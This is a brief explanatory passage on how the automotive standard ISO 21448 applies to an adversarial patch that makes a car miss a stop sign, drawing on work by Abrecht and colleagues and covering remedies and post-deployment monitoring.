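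For road vehicles, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that have no fault in the ordinary sense but don't perform their task well enough. Abrecht and colleagues use its terms to analyse an adversarial patch that makes a car miss a stop sign. The patch is a "triggering condition", which exposes a weakness in the network, and missing the sign may then lead to dangerous behaviour. They mention adversarial training and combining several sensors as possible remedies. ISO PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when they wrote and came out in December 2024.

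As Abrecht and colleagues describe it, ISO 21448 does not require a system to be free of errors inside its ODD, but developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable. They must also keep monitoring the system in the field to check their risk estimate and identify new risks. A carmaker that follows the standard would have to keep recording cases where its cars miss stop signs after they are on the road, including signs that somebody has tampered with.
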